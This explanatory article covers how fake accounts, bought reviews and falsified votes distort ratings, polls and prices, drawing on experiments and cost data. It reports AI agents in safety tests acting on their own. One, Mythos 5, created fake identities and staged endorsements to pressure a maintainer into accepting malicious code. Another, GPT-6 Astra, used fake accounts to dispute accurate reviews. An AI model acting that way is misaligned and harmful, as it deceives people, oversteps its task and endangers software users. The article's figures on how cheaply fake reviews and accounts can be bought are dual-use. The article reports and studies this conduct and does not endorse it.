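# How AI systems can shift beliefs by distorting ratings, polls, trends and forecast prices

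## Public aggregate signals and the ways AI could distort them

People choosing a restaurant, a phone or a candidate rarely check everything for themselves. They look at what other people did or thought: an average of 4.6 stars, a poll that puts one party five points ahead, a list of trending topics, the betting odds on an election. These are aggregate signals, public numbers or rankings that someone computes from many people's inputs and that readers take as evidence of quality, opinion or probability.

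Relying on ratings, polls, trends and forecast prices is mostly sensible, because the pooled judgement of a crowd can beat that of an expert. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) stress in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that this depends on the judgements being independent. A shopper can learn a lot from a thousand reviews by a thousand buyers, but only about as much as from a single advertisement if one seller wrote them all, and the two sets of reviews look alike on the page.

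Anyone who can alter the inputs to a rating or poll can change what people believe without speaking to them. This is indirect belief manipulation. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) examines the direct kind. Its experiments put AI-run debaters into simulated online discussions to argue against the majority view, and opinion among the simulated participants shifted by 12.5 to 33.2 per cent, depending on the topic. In a real debate of that sort, people see the argument and can answer it or wonder who is making it. Someone reading a manipulated star rating sees only what looks like other people's independent judgement, with no speaker whose motives they might question. Passing off a coordinated campaign as spontaneous public support is usually called astroturfing.

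### From a false entry to a changed belief

A fake review does nothing by itself. For a belief to shift, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone falsifies inputs, such as votes, reviews, survey answers or trades.
2. The published number moves.
3. Readers see the number.
4. They update on it without fully discounting it. Discounting means giving a signal less weight because someone may have manipulated it.

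An attempt to shift beliefs by distorting a public signal can fail at any step. Platforms may delete the false entries before they have much effect, although their record is poor. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, researchers bought 27,309 fake engagements on social media and found more than 93 per cent of them still online four weeks later. The distorted signal may also reach few people. Schroeder and colleagues recount that during the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. That operation relied more on posts than on ratings, but a distorted number is limited in the same way if few people see it.

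The evidence tends to cover the start of the chain, because counting fake accounts is much easier than measuring changes in belief. A news story about ten thousand fake accounts often establishes only the first link. So in each of the nine cases that follow, it matters which links someone observed and which they inferred.

### What a reader can recover from a distorted number

The fourth link is the least obvious, and a small calculation helps. Suppose that half of the people who tried a product approve of it. A fifth of the published entries are fake, and every fake entry is positive. Honest entries then make up 0.8 of the total, and the published approval figure is

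0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60.

The fake entries raise the published approval figure by ten points, from 50% to 60%. A reader who knows that a fifth of the entries are fake positives can recover the true figure by subtracting the fake share and dividing by the honest share: (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. In general, if *s* is the published figure and *f* is the share of fake positive entries, true approval is (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). Manipulation of any size therefore has no effect on the beliefs of readers who understand it exactly.

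Readers almost never know *f*, and they may not know which way the fakes point either. A rival could have planted negative entries, in which case the correction is *s* / (1 − *f*). Here is what the same published 60 per cent implies under different assumptions:

| What the reader assumes | Implied true approval |
|---|---|
| No fakes | 60% |
| 10% fake, all positive | 56% |
| 20% fake, all positive | 50% |
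| 30% fake, all positive | 43% |
| 20% fake, all negative | 75% |

A reader can't tell from the published figure which of these rows is correct, even if they know what share of the entries is fake. A reader who knows that a fifth are fake, has no prior view of the product, and thinks both directions equally likely will estimate 62.5 per cent, midway between 50 and 75. That is further from the truth than the raw number was. Collecting more entries doesn't help either. Random error in an honest poll shrinks as the sample grows, but if a fifth of the entries are fake, the gap between 50 and 75 is as wide with a million entries as with a thousand.

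Platforms could in principle report what share of their accounts are fake. All the major ones acknowledge that some of their accounts are bots, spam or false, according to *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty*, but the proportion has long caused concern and dispute. Removal counts don't settle the dispute because they don't show how many fake accounts remain. For example, *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of detection methods, reports that Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in 2021.

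Suspicion of fake ratings can also mislead readers. Suppose a second product has no fake entries, so its page shows its true approval of 60 per cent. A reader who has learned to expect a fifth of entries to be fake praise applies the usual correction and arrives at 50. The honest seller loses ten points in that reader's estimate because of other sellers' fraud, and the better product becomes indistinguishable from the worse one. The honest seller now also has a reason to buy fake entries. Other readers give the published figure too little weight. Someone who expected 40 per cent approval and gives the published 60 only half weight moves to 50, when they should have moved to 60. Experiments on prediction markets have found people ignoring sound prices in this way. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some manipulators may even welcome exposure, since the resulting confusion serves them as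 well as a successful deception would.

### Fake identities

Most aggregate signals count people, or accounts that stand for people. The common way to falsify one is therefore to use many fake identities, such as accounts, survey respondents or wallets, that one actor controls and the system counts as separate people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher Douceur that showed why the tactic is so hard to prevent.

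Douceur considers a network with no trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant. The network can still require proof of effort, for instance by making every newcomer solve a computational puzzle. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can then pass as ten members. If the newcomers don't all take the test at the same moment, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and create any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails, because once the attacker holds as many identities as the rules require for vouching, those identities can admit any number of others. He concluded that only a central authority can rule the attack out under realistic conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that such an authority has to check people manually or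 in person, which can be expensive.

Websites usually require only a phone number to verify a new account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to receive the verification text for a fake account. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the difference between the American and Japanese prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. List prices are only a rough guide because the services vary in reliability. When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21 per cent of the time and another's over 90 per cent.

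The true cost per account can also be lower than it looks, because one phone number can serve several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) estimates the saving from published prices for Google accounts, using 14 cents for a bulk SIM card and about half a cent per account for other costs. Five accounts sharing a card cost about 3.4 cents each, compared with 14.6 cents when every account has its own. A platform that multiplies the number of accounts by the price of a SIM would overestimate the cost of creating them about fourfold.

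### Four roles for AI

A human operator can use AI as a tool, picking the target and having a language model write the messages and replies. This has already happened. The Cambridge researchers cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. Larger swarms of AI personas that fabricate a consensus are still mostly a projection.

An AI agent, a program built on a language model that takes actions by itself, might also fabricate support on its own initiative. The clearest example comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a hard cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise, and created several fake identities to press the project's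 maintainer into approving it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent posted endorsements from its fake accounts, and that after a user exposed the malware, it timed further endorsements to look like independent feedback.

A few comments in a code discussion are much smaller in scale than a national poll, but the mechanism is the same. Here it failed at the last step, when the maintainer saw the apparent support and refused the code anyway. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind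 in nine of its 43 runs.

Follow-up work suggests that more than one model behaves this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through similar simulated exercises, and six of them at least sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. In a companion test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), the model used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually included statements that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it's hard to say what it would do on the real internet. All of these tests were about hacking, so they don't measure how often an agent with an ordinary task, such as selling a product, would fake reviews.

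An AI system may also act as a repeater, taking in a distorted figure and passing it on to someone who never sees the original. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes shopping agents that respond to rankings and to other agents' reviews, and cites evidence that language-model agents follow the majority when they have low confidence and their peers appear sure. Some manipulators already seem to be targeting machines. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, apparently to get the text into language models' training data. Repeaters make it harder for people to recognize and discount distorted figures. A shopper on a review page can notice that forty reviews went up on the same afternoon, but not if they see only an assistant's summary saying that most buyers like the product.

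Finally, AI can help detect fake accounts. Detectors typically look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. AI-run personas with varied language and posting times weaken that clue, and so do hired humans. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) notes that methods built to catch many accounts by one creator can't be expected to work when a different real person opens each account. Still, a detector can be useful without catching every fake. If it yields a decent estimate of the fake share, *f*, and the platform publishes it, readers have the value they were missing.

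### Which costs AI lowers

Manipulation was already cheap before language models. One buyer in the 2018 study acquired 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or 11 cents each, from people doing small online jobs. Anything that had to read as if a person meant it cost more. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 finding that about ten euros bought either 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, so one comment cost as much as 450 views. Part of that difference is presumably the cost of writing the comments, which a language model can do for almost nothing.

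Douceur's paper opens with a line from the media scholar Judith Donath, who reports the claim that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". AI can supply that time and energy. It can keep hundreds of personas consistent for months, with memories and habits of speech, and change tactics when a platform changes its checks. Puzzles meant to stop programs, such as CAPTCHAs, never cost much to get past, since human solvers charged 70 cents per thousand. But GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs often ended at this stage because the model failed a CAPTCHA or couldn't get a disposable email address.

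When an operator has to pay for identities, free AI labour does little to lower the cost of manipulation. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates the cost of manipulating Community Notes, the feature on X through which users rate fact-checks, at about $3 a month for each phone-verified account and five cents for each vote. An AI that cast the votes for free would save under 2 per cent of the cost of a single vote from a new account. Stricter identity checks raise the $3 cost of each account.

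AI likewise can't reduce the money a manipulator stands to lose in a market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and readers take the price as the event's probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 and the event's true probability is 50 per cent, so the contract is worth 50 cents. A manipulator who wants the public to see 60 per cent must buy from everyone willing to sell at 60 cents, and loses ten cents on average on each contract. If better-informed traders sell 100,000 contracts at that price, the expected loss is $10,000. The loss is the same whether a person or a program places the orders, and spreading them over a hundred wallets doesn't reduce it.

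## Experiments that falsified song charts and comment scores

Buying accounts or trades works only if readers react to the resulting number. Ordinary data can't show whether they do, because a song with many downloads may be popular because it is good. To find out, researchers have to falsify popularity figures and watch what people do next. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2006 to 2013 and involved no AI. They are still the most direct evidence on social influence, which is how seeing others' choices or judgements affects one's own.

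### Parallel worlds and an upside-down chart

The Music Lab was a website where visitors could play and download 48 songs by unknown bands. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the choices of 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers.

Some visitors, in the independent condition, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used each song's share of these visitors' downloads to measure its appeal without the influence of other people's choices. The remaining visitors also saw how many people had downloaded each song, and the site assigned them at random to one of eight "worlds". Each world had the same songs and its own download counter, which started at zero. With the same songs and the same kind of listener in all eight worlds, the researchers could check whether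 a hit was bound to be a hit, which nobody can do in a real music market because it runs only once.

Showing download counts made success more unequal. All eight worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the independent group. This coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song gets them all. Success also became harder to predict. On average, a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in a single column sorted by downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

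Those counts were all true. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran the site again with 12,207 participants and falsified the chart. They let real downloads build up for a while, then inverted the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped its position and download count with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. After that, the site counted new downloads normally.

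For most songs, the false ranking partly came true, and songs promoted by the swap went on to attract more real downloads than their appeal warranted. But the very best songs recovered. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) tracked the top and bottom songs after they changed places. Among the later half of the listeners, the better song again got more downloads in both worlds, 75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other.

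Total downloads fell too, presumably because the chart led people to songs they didn't like. A false chart can therefore hurt the site that publishes it as well as the songs it demotes, so the site has some reason to keep the chart accurate.

### One false vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested a much smaller falsification on a live news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave each new comment a false up-vote, a false down-vote or neither. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

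*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a paper in *Science*, reports that a false up-vote on a comment made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to up-vote it and raised the comment's final score by 25 per cent. False down-votes had no such lasting effect, because some readers added down-votes while others up-voted the comment to correct the score, and over time the two reactions cancelled out.

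If people generally behave like this, a manipulator can gain by faking praise for themselves but not by faking criticism of a rival, though a larger test on Reddit casts doubt on this. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) had a program cast random votes on tens of thousands of posts and comments. They checked the scores four days later, after subtracting their own vote.

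| Where the false vote went | Effect of an up-vote on the average final score | Effect of a down-vote | What decides position on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | None overall | Time of posting |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% | Score |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant change | −37% | Score, within each thread |

The last column may explain the disagreement. On the news site a down-voted comment stayed where it was, so readers who thought the score unfair could see it and vote it back up. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that one early down-vote in a long thread can be enough to push a comment out of sight. They couldn't check this because they didn't record where each comment stood. The two sites also have different users. But if the explanation is right, readers' sense of fairness protects against unfair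 down-votes only on sites that keep down-voted comments visible.

A false up-vote also made no difference to most posts and a large difference to a few, which these averages don't show. Most Reddit posts finish with a score of two or less regardless of manipulation, but a false up-vote raised a post's chance of reaching 2,000 points by about a quarter.

Additional false support seems to have a quickly diminishing effect. Van de Rijt describes an earlier experiment in which he and colleagues gave real money to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects given four donations went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as projects given none. They attracted less than twice as many as projects given one, and that difference could be due to chance. The planted donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal.

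### Learning, conformity and visibility

A false count could produce these results in at least three ways. People may learn from it, taking others' choices as evidence that a song is good. They may conform to the crowd, whatever they privately think. Or the count may move the song up the page, where more people come across it and judge it by their own taste. Only in the first case does the number itself change what someone believes about the song.

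Visibility matters a lot. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Hogg and Lerman that found an item's position had twice the impact of social influence. But visibility can't explain the whole effect. The first Music Lab experiment placed the songs at random for each visitor, so a high count didn't give a song a better position, and inequality still rose. The news site listed comments by time, so the false up-vote didn't change a comment's position either.

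Epstein and colleagues tried to separate the effect of seeing an item's popularity from the effect of its visibility. Visitors voted for AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals in worlds that showed or hid the vote counts and arranged the pictures as a list or a cloud. Showing popularity raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.08 after allowing for layout. But popular animals also appeared larger in the worlds that showed vote counts, so visibility may still explain some of the effect. The experiment was also small, with 549 voters across 16 worlds.

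In the Music Lab, the counts seem to have changed which songs people tried. A reanalysis by Krumme and colleagues, which Epstein and colleagues summarise, splits each decision into choosing a song to play and choosing whether to download it. It found social influence only in the choice of what to play, and none in whether people downloaded a song once they had heard it. This would also explain why a later laboratory study with only ten songs found no social influence, since participants had time to listen to all of them.

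In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues had 1,008 people pick a small black-and-white image from a set, alter it and pass it on. Here too, people favoured popular images when they could see how often others had picked each one. According to the researchers' model of the choices, picking by popularity mostly replaced picking at random, while choices based on the image itself stayed about as common. People relied on the count when they had no strong preference. They also had a strategic reason to use it, because their instructions were to make something that later participants would pick.

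Unlike with songs, a reader has usually read a comment before voting on it. A false up-vote might still raise the score without changing anyone's mind, by attracting more of the users who tend to up-vote. Taylor reports little evidence of that. The team observed the same users repeatedly, and the share of up-votes rose within subgroups of them, which the researchers interpret as a change of opinion. But a vote doesn't show whether the voter privately thought better of the comment or just went along.

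Laboratory experiments show that people follow others both to fit in and to learn from them. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people heard a group give a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, and 37 per cent of their answers followed it. The figure fell to 9 per cent when one other person answered correctly. It's hard to see this as learning, because the right answer was in plain view. In a later experiment that van de Rijt reviews, participants earned money for guessing which of two urns a ball had come from, after seeing one ball themselves and hearing everyone's earlier guesses. Although they had no reason to be agreeable, they still followed mistaken majorities, but less than a perfectly rational learner would have done.

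### How long a false lead lasts

Van de Rijt gives a condition for a false lead to survive. An inferior option A keeps its lead over a better option B only if

P(next person picks A) ≥ the share of earlier people who picked A.

Suppose that 15 per cent of people would pick A if left alone, but 95 per cent of the first choosers happened to pick it. If newcomers settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them pick A. Social influence has clearly raised that figure, but it is still well under 95, so the displayed share drops. The next people see a weaker signal, and A drifts down towards 15 per cent.

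The drift can take a while. Suppose, in the same example, that the 95 per cent comes from the first 100 votes and that the site displays a running total. The gap between the displayed share and 15 per cent then shrinks, on average, with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. After about 30 more votes, most new voters are choosing B, but the total still shows A ahead until about 520 votes have been cast. This lag hardly matters for a pop song, but it could matter a good deal for a poll in the week before an election.

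Real listeners did correct themselves in this way. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each of the original Music Lab's 16 influence worlds into an earlier and a later half, and in 15 of them the later downloads matched the songs' appeal more closely. He then ran a longer experiment in which online workers chose between two options, such as pictures, songs or election candidates, and the less appealing one was made to look more popular than it was. The more appealing option gained a stable lead every time.

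His argument assumes that people can find the unpopular option as easily as the popular one, but a comment that Reddit has hidden is harder to find. All these experiments also falsified the number only once, whereas someone with many fake accounts can keep adding votes as honest voters reduce the false lead.

AI systems that read popularity counts may be worse than people at correcting them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models, which read lyrics and recommended songs to one another through a running count. Averaged over the models, the counts moved recommendations about nine times as far from independent judgement as in the human data when the song order was random, and four times as far when popular songs were listed first. With popular songs first, later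 recommendations were on average no closer to the songs' appeal than earlier ones.

The comparison with people is loose. The human participants heard their songs and could sample as many as they liked, while each agent read exactly four sets of lyrics, and every population consisted of copies of a single model. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the list was sorted. Newer models may well do better, but in this experiment the models that followed the crowd less didn't reliably correct their errors either.

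### Hiding, delaying and shuffling

The simplest defence is to hide the count. The Music Lab's independent condition shows that this works against herding, but it also takes away a useful guide for listeners. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors to the Music Lab missed many of the best songs because they didn't know where to start among 48 titles, and that later visitors found better ones by following the counts. People may also take part less when counts are hidden. In the experiment with hybrid animals, visitors who could see popularity cast about 0.7 more votes each, on a base of 3.2.

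A site can instead hide the score until each user has voted. Glenski and Weninger describe a study in which Wu and Huberman compared a platform that did this with one that showed earlier ratings. Ratings on the first followed regular patterns, while opinions on the second ended up either neutral or polarised. But by a common rule of thumb, about 90 per cent of visitors only look and don't vote, so they would never see the score. Hiding scores also stops fake votes only from attracting honest ones, and the fake votes still count in the total.

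Delaying the display is a milder version, and the Reddit experiment gives some idea of where it might help. The program cast its votes after random delays of up to an hour. On comments, a false vote generally had less effect the later it came, and an up-vote after an hour had no significant effect. This suggests that hiding a comment's score while it is new would cover the period when false votes affect it most. On posts, a false vote an hour late had nearly as much effect as an immediate one. Hiding a post's score for that hour would probably achieve little, since Reddit would still use the votes to decide how many people see the post. Glenski and Weninger varied only the timing of votes, not what Reddit displayed, so both conclusions about hiding scores are inferences.

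Random order directly counters the effect of position. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, which Glenski and Weninger also describe, it produced the least biased ratings of the orderings tested. It also risked showing people a lot of dull material and losing their interest. Fitting everything on one screen to avoid scrolling is no substitute. The cloud layout in the hybrid animal experiment did this, and votes were more concentrated there than in the list.

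Another option, proposed by Abeliuk and colleagues, is to keep a ranking but base it on the proportion of people who download a song after playing it, so that a song gains nothing merely from being played a lot. This should stop a lucky early lead from reinforcing itself. It offers less protection against fraud, because fake accounts can download a song every time they play it.

Simulated users have so far been a poor guide to how people would respond to such designs, though they would be a cheap way to test them. *Bias Cascade* (2026) repeated the false-first-vote experiment with a language model playing a series of readers, who saw a comment about longer library hours. The model could state that an initial up-vote should attract more up-votes, but when it played the readers, every one of them up-voted the comment, whether its score started at plus one, zero or minus one.

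## Fake product reviews and star ratings

At its simplest, a star rating is the mean of all the scores that reviewers have given a product. Take a product with 20 honest reviews averaging 4.0, which add up to 80 stars. Nine false five-star reviews add another 45, and 125 stars over 29 reviews come to 4.31. In general, lifting a product with *n* reviews from an average of *m* to a target of *t* takes

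*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (5 − *t*)

five-star reviews. Going from 4.0 to 4.3 takes three false reviews for every seven honest ones, so a product with 2,000 reviews needs 858 of them.

| Starting from an average of 4.0 | 20 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| False five-star reviews needed to reach 4.3 | 9 | 858 |
| The same, if the site rounds 4.25 up to 4.3 | 7 | 667 |
| False one-star reviews needed to fall to 3.7 | 3 | 223 |
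| Honest one-star reviews to hide to reach 4.3 | 2 | 182 |

A one-star review moves a 4.0 average more than a five-star review does, because it is three stars below the average and a five-star review is only one above. Only whoever runs the page can use the method in the last row, which is hiding honest reviews. Hiding two complaints has the same effect on the rating as a seller faking nine compliments.

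Coarse rounding helps a manipulator when a rating is close to a threshold. The review site Yelp traditionally rounded to the nearest half star, so a restaurant with 20 reviews averaging 3.7 showed 3.5 stars. One more five-star review would raise its average to 3.76 and its displayed rating to 4 stars.

### How far stars move buyers

The economist Michael Luca used the same rounding to measure how star ratings affect revenue. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), he combined Yelp ratings with restaurants' revenue records from Washington State. A restaurant averaging 3.74 is almost as good as one averaging 3.76 but shows half a star less, so a jump in revenue at the threshold should come from the display. Luca estimated that an extra full star raises revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. This effect came from independent restaurants. Ratings made no difference to chains, presumably because diners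 already know what to expect from them.

Luca measured the effect of ratings, honest or not. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested false ones directly. They had 10,000 people in the UK shop for headphones, a dash-cam or a cordless vacuum cleaner on a site resembling Amazon, with a chance of receiving whatever they picked. Each search page listed five products at the same price. The consumer group Which? had rated one of the five a Best Buy, one a Don't Buy and the other three mediocre, but the shoppers didn't see those verdicts.

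With honest reviews, about one shopper in ten chose the Don't Buy product, the worst on the page. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding gushing fake reviews raised it by about 6 more. With both changes, roughly 22 per cent of shoppers chose it, slightly more than if everyone had picked at random. Another group saw sloppy fakes, in which a reviewer might admit to taking payment or describe the wrong product, and these worked about as well as the gushing ones. Fewer people in that group said they had read the reviews.

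Inflated star ratings alone had no meaningful effect on the choices of shoppers who said they distrusted customer reviews, but adding fake review text still left them worse off. Akesson and colleagues estimated the loss at 8 cents per dollar spent for distrustful shoppers and 13 cents for trusting ones, based on what a separate sample said they would pay for each product if they knew its true quality. Frequent online shoppers were more affected than occasional ones. A warning at the top of the page, with tips on spotting fakes, cut the loss by 44 per cent.

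But general suspicion doesn't help shoppers identify which ratings to suspect. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) surveyed Amazon shoppers about fake reviews, with incentives for accurate answers. The shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews are but were poor at identifying the products whose sellers had bought them, so they distrust honest sellers' ratings too.

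Gandhi and colleagues built these beliefs into a model of the Amazon marketplace. In the model, distrust makes it harder for good products to stand out, so sellers compete more on price, which offsets part of the harm to buyers. The typical cheating seller charges 23 cents more than it would in a market without fake reviews, and the typical honest seller charges 6 cents less. Buyers lose about 24 cents overall, or 1 per cent of the median purchase price. That is far below the 12 cents in the dollar that Akesson and colleagues found across all their shoppers, but in their experiment one product in five always had fake reviews, it was always the worst one, and prices couldn't change.

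### The market for bought reviews

Gandhi and colleagues identified products whose sellers had bought fake reviews by following a method from He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. Amazon sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups with some 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups more or less at random and found the products on Amazon, about 1,500 in total.

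A recruited reviewer searches Amazon for keywords that the seller supplies, buys the product at full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, the seller added a cash commission, which averaged $6.24.

Refunding a buyer in exchange for a review costs the seller less than it seems, because Amazon passes most of the purchase price back to the seller. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. Using the rates in He et al., the seller loses the $15 item, $2 in Amazon's commission, $1.64 in sales tax and 73 cents in PayPal fees, or $19.37 in all. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. A better-made product that sells for the same price but costs $20 to make would need 8.1 extra sales. Low-quality products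 with large margins therefore gain most from buying reviews.

At $19.37 per fake review, raising a product with 20 reviews from 4.0 to 4.3 stars takes nine five-star reviews and costs $174. The same increase for a product with 2,000 reviews takes 858 five-star reviews and costs about $16,600.

He and colleagues argue that sabotage is unattractive on Amazon because a seller who posts a false one-star review has to buy the rival's product at full price and gets none of the money back. That is true of each review, but it takes fewer one-star reviews than five-star reviews to move an average. If the rival's product also costs $25, three one-star reviews cost about $82 with tax and fees, less than half the cost of the nine five-star reviews needed to move an average equally far. Sabotage is probably unattractive for the other reason they give, which is that the customers a rival loses may go to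 any of a dozen competitors.

Most of the products whose sellers bought reviews were already established and decently rated. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first spotted them, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and had a median of 45 reviews. Earlier review buying that the researchers didn't observe may have inflated their ratings and review counts.

When a fake review campaign began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and the average of each week's ratings rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The products also climbed in Amazon's search results and still held most of that gain two months after the campaign ended.

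Sellers tended to cut prices and buy advertising during their review campaigns, so some of the extra sales could have had other causes. A purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, helped to separate these effects. Campaigns for 74 of the products had started just before or during the purge. Their sellers marketed them much like the others, but these products got little or no boost in reviews. Their sales rank, where 1 is the best seller, worsened by about 22 per cent, while the rank of products with campaigns at other times improved by about 16 per cent. So the bought reviews did raise sales, but it is less clear how much of the increase came from shoppers' beliefs, since a better search position also brings in buyers.

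After the campaigns, sales dropped and ratings fell below where they had started. One-star reviews became more common, especially for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when their campaign began. Two months after the campaigns for these products ended, more than a fifth of their new ratings were one-star.

On Amazon, real buyers left more one-star reviews for products with purchased reviews, particularly new products, and He and colleagues conclude that it is mostly sellers of low-quality products who buy them. They contrast this with a 2006 model by Dellarocas in which, under certain conditions, the best sellers buy the most fake reviews. Fakes would then steer shoppers towards good products, a new seller might reasonably use them to get started, and real buyers should keep leaving high ratings. A rise in one-star reviews isn't a pure measure of quality, because some buyers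 may mark a product down to correct an average they think is too high, though even they had paid for something worse than the rating led them to expect.

### What language models changed

Sellers in the Facebook market didn't need language models. They were paying for purchases by real customers, and the writing added almost nothing to the cost, so having a model write the review saves little of the $19.37. A model can save a larger share of the cost on a site that accepts reviews from anyone with a phone-verified account. At the average US price of 26 cents per verification, nine accounts cost about $2.34, and writing nine plausible reviews was probably the larger expense until a model could do it.

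People can't reliably recognise fake reviews written by language models. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), participants tried to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model. They were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to misjudge fake negative ones. Language models did no better. They tended to accept reviews as real, and their judgements depended on superficial features such as length.

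More convincing text may not sway many more shoppers, because the sloppy fakes already worked well in the UK experiment. It probably matters more for getting past a site's filters. Language models write fluent English, and according to He and colleagues, Amazon's systems were more likely to catch reviews by bots or by low-paid foreign workers with limited English.

A classifier trained to detect AI-written reviews can do better than a general model. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Salminen and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model did well at spotting AI-written reviews that people missed. They also cite later studies suggesting that detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) summarises research finding that AI-written reviews are often more readable and coherent than human ones but less specific and emotional, with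 a more mechanical structure. These are average differences, and a seller who knows about them can make a review look more human by asking the model to add a few spelling mistakes and a complaint about the packaging.

This makes it hard to say how many reviews on the big platforms are AI-written. Suppose the true share is 3 per cent, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those reviews while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the human ones. It flags

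0.80 × 3% + 0.05 × 97% = 7.25%

of all reviews. That is more than double the true share, and two-thirds of the flags are wrong. An analyst who knows both error rates can work back to 3 per cent, but the rates come from test sets and may not hold for other products or newer models. If the detector in fact flags 7 per cent of human reviews, the same 7.25 per cent implies that only about 0.3 per cent are AI-written.

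An AI-written review isn't necessarily fake, since a real buyer may have asked a chatbot to tidy up their notes. Estimates of how many reviews are fake vary widely. A 2023 UK government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, found that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. Akesson and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews that classed around 42 per cent as fake or unreliable. If all the fakes are five-star, a product showing 4.4 stars would have a true average of about 4.3 at the lower figure and just under 4.0 at the higher.

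### Looking at reviewers instead of text

A seller can reword a fake review for free, but finding new people to post it is harder. Recruits who work for many sellers can be traced because the same accounts keep appearing under otherwise unrelated products. Amazon seems to use this pattern. A study by He and colleagues found that the deletions in the March 2020 purge fell heavily on particular reviewers and didn't target particular products. Good presentation didn't protect reviews either, since across the study's full dataset, the reviews Amazon deleted were longer than the ones it kept and had nearly twice as many photos.

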